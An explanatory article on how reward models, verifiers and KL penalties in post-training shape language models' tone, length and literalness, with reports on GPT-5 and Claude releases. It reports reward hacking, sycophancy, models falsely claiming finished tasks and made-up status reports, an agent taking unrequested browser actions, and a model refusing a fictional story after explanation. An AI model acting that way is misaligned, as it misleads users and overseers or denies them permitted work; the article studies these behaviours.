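# How reward design in RLHF and RLVR shapes conversational style and instruction-following

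## How a reward changes the way a model talks

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled manner of answering people. They then turn it into an assistant through a series of shorter stages called post-training. Some of these stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards the replies that scored well.

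Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. Its tone can therefore vary. It may answer the same question warmly or coldly, each with some probability, and training changes those probabilities.

The two most important sources of reward are reward models and verifiers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which replies people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier, a program that checks a stated condition, such as whether the answer matches a known one or the code passes its tests. Developers adopt these rewards to get more helpful or more accurate replies, but the training updates act on whole replies, so they also affect length and courtesy.

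### One prompt through three stages

Suppose a user writes, "My pancake recipe takes 300 g of flour and 2 eggs for 4 people. I'm cooking for 10 and nervous about it. How much flour do I need?" A model could give the correct amount in a curt reply, "750 g," or in a considerate one, "You need 750 g. That's 75 g a person, times 10. The eggs go up in the same proportion, from 2 to 5. Pancakes forgive small mistakes, so you'll be fine."

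Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the network to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts. If the demonstrations resemble the considerate pancake reply, that reply becomes more likely. Nobody compares the two replies at this stage, so the curt one becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one.

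RLHF puts the replies side by side. A rater reads both and picks one. InstructGPT's team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows, with r(A) for the reward of reply A:

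P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward, so it depends only on that difference. When the rewards are equal, raters split evenly. With a gap of 0.1, they choose the higher-reward reply 52.5% of the time, with a gap of 1, 73%, and with a gap of 3, 95%. If raters choose the considerate pancake reply 73% of the time, a well-fitted reward model will score it about 1 higher. But the data doesn't include the raters' reasons. They may have liked the eggs, the reassurance or the length of the reply, and a reward model can learn to score longer replies higher, largely regardless of helpfulness.

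Preference tuning can visibly change a model's style. *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to Lambert's book on RLHF, shows how two versions of the open model Tülu 3 answer a question about what RLHF is. The version with SFT alone answers in four paragraphs of prose. The version with preference tuning gives a considerably longer answer, with much the same information arranged as numbered points with bold labels, followed by lists of applications and challenges.

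RLVR is commonly the last stage of training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3* and described the method as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. In their runs, a correct reply earned a reward of 10 and an incorrect one earned 0. For the pancake prompt, a verifier would look for a quantity in grams and compare it with 750, so both replies would pass and earn the same reward. Lambert points out in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that, for maths problems, a simple text pattern can extract the final answer however the model arrived at it. The explanation, the eggs and the kind word don't affect the score, so a reply that offers nothing useful beyond the right number can also pass.

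The scores of the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, fit this division of labour. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat replies, with a correction for length, it scored 30.4 after SFT, 49.8 after preference tuning and 51.4 after RLVR. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the same three versions scored 63.4, 59.9 and 67.3. Most of the chat gain came with preference tuning, while the maths score rose only after RLVR. This evidence is only suggestive, because AlpacaEval measures general preference rather than tone specifically.

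Developers don't always follow the usual order of stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems without SFT. It reasoned well, but its replies were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, the company started with SFT on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, and then repeated both stages. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert says the clean distinction between RLHF and RLVR is useful for teaching but rare in practice, since developers now mix many rewards in one run.

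### Comparing replies within a group

A training algorithm uses rewards to change the probabilities of a model's replies. A common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares the policy's replies with one another. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of complete replies, called rollouts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the training of R1). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes rollouts with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

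Take four rollouts for the pancake prompt: the considerate reply, the curt reply, a third correct one, and one that gives 1,200 g. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433:

(1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58 for each correct reply, and (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73 for the wrong one

Training weights the considerate reply and the curt reply equally. If all four replies had been correct, every result would be zero and the prompt would have no effect on the model.

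Dividing by the standard deviation gives a 0.1 bonus for manner as much influence as a full point for correctness when nothing else separates the replies. If all four rollouts are correct and the considerate one earns the bonus, the rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1. The same arithmetic then gives +1.73 for the considerate reply and −0.58 for each of the others.

### What the KL penalty holds in place

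Reward alone could carry a policy a long way from ordinary language. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, and the objective becomes:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own replies, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty a policy may end up producing only a handful of high-scoring replies.

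This objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines: fix one prompt, require the probabilities to add up to one, differentiate with respect to the probability of each reply and set the result to zero. That leaves log new(y) = log ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, or

new(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where ref(y) is the reference probability of reply y and new(y) its probability at the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward in the role of evidence. For questions of tone the ratio of two replies is more convenient, because the constant cancels:

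new(A) / new(B) = ref(A) / ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose a reward model scores considerate replies 0.1 higher than curt ones, and β is 0.05, which is in the range Lambert and colleagues tried for Tülu 3. The odds of a considerate reply relative to a curt one then rise by a factor of exp(0.1 / 0.05), or about 7.4. A reference policy that wrote four curt replies for each considerate one would become a policy that writes nearly two considerate replies for each curt one. By the preference formula, a 0.1 difference in reward means that raters chose the considerate reply only 52.5% of the time, so a slight preference among raters can produce a large change in tone.

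In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) treat this as a general property of the objective. At low β, they note, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability, and at a β of 0.001 the optimum is in effect a single solution. DeepSeek-AI used that coefficient for R1, but the comparison is loose, because only the ratio of reward to β matters and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. A value of β from one recipe therefore means little in another.

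In the second case, a verifier gives the curt and the considerate reply the same score. The difference in reward is zero, so their relative odds are multiplied by exp(0) = 1 and don't change, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference policy answers the pancake prompt with the considerate correct reply 20% of the time, the curt correct reply 40% of the time, and a wrong reply otherwise. With a very small β, the optimal policy gives the considerate reply about 33% of the time, the curt reply about 67% of the time, and almost never a wrong one. Accuracy rises from 60% to nearly 100%, but the curt reply is still twice as common as the considerate one.

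Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe RLVR at this optimum as a filter. It changes the total probability of the accepted replies but not each reply's share of that total. Lowering β therefore doesn't make the rarer of two equally rewarded replies more likely relative to the other. For the considerate reply to become as likely as the curt one, its reward must be higher by β times the logarithm of the initial ratio between their probabilities. With β = 0.05 and the curt reply initially twice as likely, the difference is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035.

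### Where a change of tone can come from

In theory, a correctness reward alone doesn't change a model's tone. If a model sounds different after RLVR, the cause must be something correlated with correctness, a length penalty, another reward, or training that departs from the optimum.

A correlation between tone and correctness can change a model's tone even when training follows the formula exactly, because the odds stay unchanged only between replies with equal reward. Suppose 60% of a reference policy's replies to a prompt are considerate and half of those are correct, while 40% are curt and three quarters of those are correct. Correct replies in each tone then make up 30% of the total. Once training has removed the wrong answers, the considerate share has fallen from 60% to 50%, although no one rewarded curtness. More generally, Lambert says that the algorithm raises the likelihood of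 behaviours correlated with correct answers. R1-Zero earned reward only for accuracy and for putting its reasoning inside the right tags, yet its responses grew longer during training, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

A related effect can distort measurements of tone over a whole set of prompts. Li and colleagues show that a share pooled over prompts can drift even when nothing changes within any single prompt, because training changes how much each prompt contributes to the pool. The drift was 0.057 in their small test environment. Comparing the odds prompt by prompt avoids the problem.

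A length penalty, a deduction that grows with the number of tokens, favours the curt pancake reply because the considerate one is some 40 tokens longer. With a penalty of 0.0025 per token, the curt reply's reward is 0.1 higher, and with β at 0.05 the factor of 7.4 now favours it. Developers also deliberately reward manner. After the language mixing in R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance for more readable text.

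Actual training may also never approach the optimum in the formula. Much RLVR work, including *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), sets β to zero, which removes the penalty. Lambert reports that this is usual for single-turn maths, but that the penalty is returning in long agentic tasks, where the model acts over many steps. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favours one mixture of correct replies over another. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy which always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of the original model. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that the training signal depends on whether a reply is correct, not on how probability is spread among the correct ones. The filter result depends on the penalty, so when a training run omits the penalty, a designer can't conclude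 from that result that RLVR leaves tone alone.

The outcome depends instead on the path of training. Li and colleagues analyse an idealised policy with separate parameters for each prompt. For two equally rewarded replies with probabilities p and q, and a pass rate of V, the logarithm of p/q changes at a rate proportional to (p − q)(1 − V). The more common reply therefore becomes more likely relative to the other until the pass rate reaches 100%. With the pancake figures of 40% and 20%, the curt reply would increase its lead over the considerate one even though both earned the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes the loss of variety to the objective of maximising expected reward itself, and argues that weak exploration is an incomplete explanation.

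Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so what they learn on one affects the others. To study this, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one false answer per problem. Before reinforcement learning, false answers made up about 13% of the probability the network gave to accepted answers. When each problem accepted a different false answer, that share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 accepted the same one, it ended at 16%, with wide variation between runs. With training steps three times larger, the share rose by 60 percentage points, and it rose in all ten runs.

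The experiment was about wrong answers to sums, so applying its results to tone is an extrapolation. Still, a tone can accompany a correct reply to almost any prompt, which makes it more like the widely accepted answer than the isolated one. If a tone happens to be common among rewarded replies, shared parameters could plausibly spread it, and the size of the training steps would probably affect how far it spreads.

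### Terse, curt, uncooperative and over-literal

People who complain about how a model talks after such training may mean any of four things. The replies below all answer the pancake prompt.

| Complaint | Meaning | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | Few words | "750 g, and 5 eggs. Enjoy the pancakes!" |
| Curt | Little courtesy or explanation | "The required quantity is 750 g, as follows directly from the figures already supplied in the question." |
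| Uncooperative | Refuses, stops early or argues | "Pancakes for 10 are more trouble than they're worth. I'd make something else." |
| Over-literal | Does only what the words say | "Happy to help! You need 750 g of flour: 300 g divided by 4 is 75 g a person, and 75 times 10 is 750. Good luck on the day!" |

The terse reply is the shortest of the four, but it is friendly and covers the eggs. The curt reply is about twice as long. The over-literal reply is the longest and warmest, but it leaves a nervous cook with 2 eggs for 10 people. The bare "750 g." from earlier is terse, curt and over-literal at once, which helps explain why people treat the three complaints as one.

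The rewards score these replies differently. A verifier that looks for 750 g passes the terse, curt and over-literal replies and fails only the uncooperative one. A length penalty favours the terse reply over the curt one, and would remove the arithmetic and good wishes from the over-literal reply without adding the missing eggs. Making replies longer does not fix curtness either, as the table's second row shows.

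Over-literalness is the hardest of the four to score, because it depends on what the user meant. The InstructGPT raters had instructions to infer the intent of the prompt's writer and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They also recorded separately whether a reply attempted the correct task, whether it satisfied any explicit constraint, and whether it was appropriate for a customer assistant, which a single preference score would combine. But the raters had not written most of the prompts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that their reading of a prompt could differ from what its writer intended. For example, a rater who sees only the pancake question has to guess whether the cook has already thought about the eggs.

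## What developers and users report about terse, curt and uncooperative models

In 2025 and 2026, users complained publicly that new models were terse, curt, uncooperative or over-literal. Most of these complaints concern OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies have described some of the same habits in launch posts, system cards (reports on a model's training and safety tests) and prompting guides for developers.

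### Shorter and colder replies from GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o and four other models. Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Users found the answers shorter and less engaging, even to simple questions. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) adds that experienced users found the model more structured than GPT-4o but without its charm. One Reddit user wrote, in a post that drew 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

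OpenAI had intended part of this change. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis. Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it wanted to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's replies to conversations typical of ChatGPT traffic for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast model in the GPT-5 system. In early tests on live traffic, the share of replies that were sycophantic fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI also acknowledged in the launch post that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction.

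This evidence about a reward is unusually direct because the model's trainers describe both the reward and a measured change in behaviour. But OpenAI measured flattery, while users complained about coldness and reply length. If the scorer sometimes scored a friendly opening as flattery, the same reward would have made the model colder too. Neither document reports a measurement of warmth or reply length that could show whether the reward caused the complaints.

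OpenAI quickly gave in to the complaints. On 10 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return and that ChatGPT would show which model was answering. On 15 August the company announced a "warmer and friendlier" GPT-5. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (2025) reproduces the post, in which OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told journalists that the first version had been "just very to the point". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that users had found the model too cold, and the new tone would reach everyone within a day.

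The warmer version drew its own backlash, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer about to release a product built on GPT-5 objected that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it hadn't before. The programmer also didn't know whether the update covered only the ChatGPT app or also the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model.

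If OpenAI's internal tests are right, developers can add some warmth without adding flattery, so reward designers should score the two separately. The update addressed only curtness. Adding "Good question" to the bare "750 g" reply to the pancake prompt makes it friendlier, but the reply still leaves out the explanation and the eggs.

### Missing summaries and progress updates

By 2026, many reports of terseness concerned agents, which are models that carry out tasks by making tool calls, such as running a command or searching the web. A user who can't see those steps depends on the model to describe them. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's general guide to current Claude models, describes the latest ones as more direct and less verbose than their predecessors, and says they may move from a tool call to the next action without a summary. The guide suggests adding a line to the prompt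 that asks for a quick summary after any task involving tools.

The effect is stronger in Fable, one of Anthropic's model families. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates than Fable 5 during long runs of tool calls. The gap widens as the run gets longer and as the developer raises the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks. Users may see nothing for minutes and then receive a final message that covers only the last step. Fable 5.2 also sometimes writes few updates, and Anthropic notes that it may make its first tool call without saying what it is about to do. The company advises developers to ask for an opening line and regular updates.

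Fable 5 can instead compress its writing too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after many tool calls the model can write dense shorthand, with arrows in place of sentences and references to reasoning that the user never saw. In that style, the pancake answer might be "300/4 → 75 → ×10 = 750 g; eggs same → 5". This is shorter than the considerate reply and contains everything the cook needs, but a nervous cook has to decode it. Anthropic suggests instructing the model to save space by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, and to avoid fragments, abbreviations and arrow chains. Under this instruction, the model may use shorthand between tool calls but should write the final report in complete sentences.

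These habits are compatible with rewards that check only the finished work, which give no credit for keeping the user informed. Anthropic's guides describe the habits and how to counter them with prompts, but don't attribute them to a reward.

### Refusals, arguments and unfinished work

The clearest complaint of uncooperativeness is in *I used to love Claude* (Grush, 11 July 2026), which reported that Claude had begun to misread Grush's intentions and argue with him. Claude refused to help him with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims, and kept refusing after he explained that it was fiction. He then entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Sonnet 5, and it wrote the scenario without objection. He met similar resistance when he asked about Zoroaster's influence on Judaism and when he discussed financial planning.

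A model that samples its replies can refuse a request once and comply the next time without having changed. Two attempts therefore give little information about how often it refuses. One refusal in two attempts gives a 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate of about 1% to 99%.

The article also ran a reader poll, which drew 168 votes. 36% said Claude had become far too preachy and pushed back too hard, 14% said they had run into the problem once or twice, and 39% said they had had no problem. Readers chose whether to vote, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 points on each figure, so the poll can't show whether annoyed or contented users are more common.

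Grush met the most pushback from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes Opus 4.8 as direct and opinionated, with little language that validates the user. A user could easily feel contradicted more often by a model with this style, which fits part of the complaint but doesn't account for an outright refusal to write a short story.

Agents can also be uncooperative by leaving work unfinished. Fable 5 occasionally ends its turn by promising to run a command without running it, or asks permission for something it already has enough information to do. Anthropic reports the same of Fable 5.1 on complex tasks that run without supervision, where the model may ask "Shall I apply this?" about a step the original request covered. In very long sessions, Fable 5 may propose starting afresh or cut its own work short. Anthropic says this happens most often when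 the surrounding software shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, so developers can remove one cause by hiding the countdown, without retraining the model.

An agent may also misreport how the work went. For long runs, Anthropic advises developers to instruct Fable 5 to check each claim of progress against the result of a tool call and to mention failed tests and skipped steps. In the company's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. A report that omits a failed test falls between terseness and uncooperativeness, because it is shorter but lacks the fact the user most needs.

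Training can address this behaviour directly. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 launch post that reasoning models may learn to lie about having completed a task, because claiming success can earn a high reward. To train GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI built tasks that were partly or wholly impossible because of missing network access, broken tools or missing images, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. On impossible coding tasks, the rate of deceptive replies fell from 47% for the earlier model o3 to 17% for GPT-5's reasoning model. When browsing tools were broken, it fell from 61% to 11%. The two models differ in more than this reward, but the improvement was in the behaviour that the reward targeted.

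### Instructions taken at their word

Reports on Opus 4.7 often described it as too literal. i-SCOOP's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.7 vs ChatGPT 5.5* (2026), a comparison by outside commentators, gives the example of a request to improve a proposal. Opus 4.6 inferred what the user probably wanted and rewrote the proposal substantially, while Opus 4.7 kept strictly to the wording of the request and changed much less.

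Anthropic says Opus 4.8 likewise doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next on its own or infer requests the user hasn't made, particularly at low effort. A developer who wants formatting applied to every section has to say so. Anthropic presents this as an advantage for software that needs predictable output, such as a program that extracts data from forms.

Better instruction-following can therefore look like worse performance. Suppose a company uses a model to review code and tells it to report only serious problems. An older model lists minor bugs anyway. Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly and find the same bugs, but leave the minor ones out of its report. The company sees fewer bugs reported and may conclude that the new model is worse at finding them. Anthropic advises asking for every finding with an estimate of its severity, then filtering the list.

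Anthropic also says that its latest models are "trained for precise instruction following" and that, as a result, a user who asks for suggested changes may get suggestions when they wanted the changes made. This statement comes from people who know the training, and it links that training to literalness, but it doesn't identify which stage or reward was responsible.

### Longer replies and unrequested work

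Reports on successive releases differ on whether models are becoming terser, even among the models of one company, which suggests that post-training doesn't simply make models terser over time. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that this model's replies are longer than those of earlier Opus models. The table compares the guides' descriptions of four Claude models.

| Model | Towards less | Towards more |
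|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Short answers to simple lookups; few emoji | Much longer answers to open-ended questions; more regular progress updates |
| Opus 5 | Fewer reported bugs when the prompt asks for caution | Longer replies and files; more narration of its steps and corrections |
| Fable 5 | Shorthand after long runs | Surveys of options it won't pursue; long explanations; occasional unrequested actions |
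| Fable 5.1 | Fewer progress updates than Fable 5; less bold type and fewer lists | Longer sentences; unrequested fixes and extra test files |

Fable 5.1 writes less commentary than Fable 5 while it works, but its prose may be denser and it may do more than the task requires. A single verbosity score would hide these differences.

Practitioners also report models taking too much initiative. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, left Fable 5 working on a fault in a web page and returned to find it opening browser windows on his computer to inspect the problem. He hadn't asked it to use a browser. i-SCOOP describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as becoming more autonomous at about the time Opus 4.7 became more literal.

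Each of these reports compares a model with the one before it. "Longer" in the Opus 5 guide means longer than in earlier Opus models, and "fewer updates" in the Fable 5.1 guide means fewer than in Fable 5. These comparisons can show that behaviour changed between two releases, but they can't be combined to rank the models by how talkative they are.

### Rival causes

A new release usually changes more than the reward, and several other changes could produce the same complaints.

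The developer may have wanted the new manner. OpenAI, for example, wanted GPT-5 to flatter users less and used a reward to train it to do so. But a company can also change a model's manner with new demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning or a few lines of instructions. When OpenAI announced a warmer GPT-5, it didn't say whether it had retrained the model or changed its instructions, so that episode can't be counted as evidence about rewards.

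Those instructions usually sit in the system prompt, which the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. It found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but the tone may still have changed. Anyone who moved from an older model to Fable 5 in Claude Code changed both the model and most of its instructions. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the past and present system prompts of its Claude apps but not those of Claude Code, so outsiders can check only some of these changes. OpenAI also expects developers to set the model's manner, and its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends an explicit personality for customer-facing products. However, OpenAI considers system prompts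 a weaker influence on a model's output than post-training.

Sometimes a different model is answering. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 launched as a system of several models, with a router that sends each message to a fast model or a reasoning model, and a smaller version takes over once users reach their usage limits. Users also suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models than before and that OpenAI had shortened answers to save money, but they were guessing from outside the company. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning beat o3 while producing 50–80% fewer output tokens. It presented this as evidence of more efficient thinking, which doesn't necessarily shorten the visible answer.

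Effort settings complicate comparisons further, because their effects differ between models. Low effort makes Opus 4.8 more literal, high effort makes Fable 5.1 quieter while it works, and lower effort in Opus 5 reduces thinking without reliably shortening the reply. Anthropic also warns that the same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking in Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so running both at high effort isn't a controlled comparison.

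Grush suspects that the refusals arose because Anthropic tightened its safety guardrails across several models after a dispute with the US government over Fable 5. His own experience fits this poorly, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 gave him the least trouble, and a general tightening should have affected them too. Anthropic also runs separate programs on Fable 5, called classifiers, that can block requests about hacking, biology or the model's hidden reasoning. The API returns a special refusal marker when this happens, and developers can have Opus 4.8 answer instead. These classifiers are unlikely to be the cause, because the refusals Grush describes were arguments within the conversation, about religion and fiction.

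Attachment to the old model can also bias users' judgement of the new one. Altman wrote that people were more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models users depended on was a mistake. The complaint about GPT-5 can still be true, and OpenAI's own executives agreed that the model had been formal and to the point.

Finally, the model may have written the missing text, but the user can't see it. Fable 5.1 writes short notes between tool calls, but the blocks that hold them are returned empty under the default display setting. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check this setting first, then look for old instructions that suppress updates, and only then ask the model for more.

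Each of these causes calls for a different control:

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Deliberate product choice | Look in the launch post and system card for behaviour the developer set out to change |
| System prompt | Give both models the same system prompt, or none |
| Routing | Request a fixed model version and record which model answered |
| Effort setting | Test each model at several levels |
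| Safety filters | Count blocked requests separately from refusals that the model writes |
| Cost limits | Stay within usage limits and allow both models the same number of tokens |
| Attachment | Hide the models' names from the people who judge the replies |
| Display setting | Read the raw output as well as what the app shows |

### Comparing a model before and after one stage

Even with these controls, a difference between two released models still reflects every training change between them. To find out what one stage did, a researcher must compare checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after that stage, using the same prompts and settings.

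Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 checkpoints from five families of open models to find where in training sycophancy begins. They gave every checkpoint the same multiple-choice questions, with the options in the same order. Each question appeared once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". In a separate test, they let the model answer first and then objected, without giving a reason or naming another option.

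In one test, every base model, meaning one with pretraining only, already shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. In the other, the base models mostly kept their answers after an objection, but every post-trained checkpoint dropped answers. A user who saw only the finished model might have blamed preference training for both behaviours, since both look like agreeing too easily.

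The study also shows that how often a model changes its answer can be a misleading measure of how much suggestions influence it. Yao and colleagues measured a model's lead, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one, and how much the suggestion reduced it. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested answer 0.3, for a lead of ln 2, or 0.69. A second model gives them 0.9 and 0.05, for a lead of ln 18, or 2.89. A suggestion that reduces each lead by 1 changes only the first model's answer, although it moves both models equally.

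The same problem arises with tone. A reward that multiplies the odds of a considerate reply by 7.4, as in the earlier example, raises its share from 1% to about 7% in one model and from 40% to 83% in another. Users would probably notice only the second change. Researchers should therefore compare the odds of a considerate reply on each prompt before and after the training stage. Yao and colleagues could read the probabilities of multiple-choice answers directly from the model, but estimating the odds for tone requires sampling many whole replies and scoring them.

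The study's checkpoints already include a suitable pair from an open model, Tülu 3 just before and just after RLVR. Sending both the same conversational prompts would show how RLVR changed the model's conversational style. Only the developers of GPT-5 and Claude have the intermediate checkpoints needed to run this test on those models.

Even this comparison measures the effect of the whole stage, including its training prompts, number of steps and every reward in the mix. To isolate one reward, a developer has to start two runs from the same checkpoint and change only that reward. For GPT-5, one run would include the sycophancy score and the other would leave it out. If the model trained with the score were colder or briefer on the same prompts, and the difference were larger than the variation between repeated runs, the sycophancy reward would be the cause.

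## Training on human preferences without rewarding length and flattery

Since 2023, researchers have studied reply length by comparing models trained with different rewards but nearly the same setup otherwise. Their experiments show how preference training lengthens replies, and the same mechanism can make a model more flattering.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Raters prefer longer replies only slightly. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured reply lengths in a widely used set of dialogues from Anthropic. The replies that raters chose averaged 79.6 tokens, and the ones they rejected averaged 75.7. This preference is often reasonable. For example, the considerate pancake reply is longer than the curt one partly because it covers the eggs.

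The reward model then learns to use length as a cue because it is easy to detect, whereas noticing that a reply left out the eggs takes some understanding of the recipe. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked individual pairs of replies through the training of several reward models. On most pairs, the models gave the two replies similar scores throughout training. When they confidently predicted a winner, they usually picked the longer reply, and this bias also caused most of their confident mistakes.

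Reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's slight preference for longer answers. In WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. By the preference formula, a reward model that learned only this pattern would give the longer of two answers ln(0.557 / 0.443), or 0.23, more reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23 / 0.04), or roughly 300. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it still shifts the policy toward longer answers.

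The policy also starts to write replies of a length that raters rarely saw. Park and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The trained policy implies a reward for each reply, β × log(policy probability / reference probability), where β is a constant. Their DPO models wrote replies about twice as long as those in the data. The implied reward had little or no relation to length on the original replies, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the policy's own replies. Checking only the original data would have missed this length bias.

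Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the general problem over-optimisation. As training raises the score, real quality first improves and then gets worse. He describes an experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's score kept rising on that reward model but no longer rose on the other.

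### How much early RLHF gained from length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from longer replies. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings, with preferences from human raters (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). They then sorted replies into 20-token bands by length and compared the reward before and after RLHF within each band, so that a large change in length couldn't explain any gain.

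They then discarded the reward model and ran the same training with a reward for length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

In WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so a reply of 78 tokens earned 0.5 whatever its content.

| Setting | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
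| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is the least reliable of these shares because few replies from before and after training fell into the same length bands. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. Stack's share is probably higher because its replies were already close to the maximum length, which left little to gain from making them longer.

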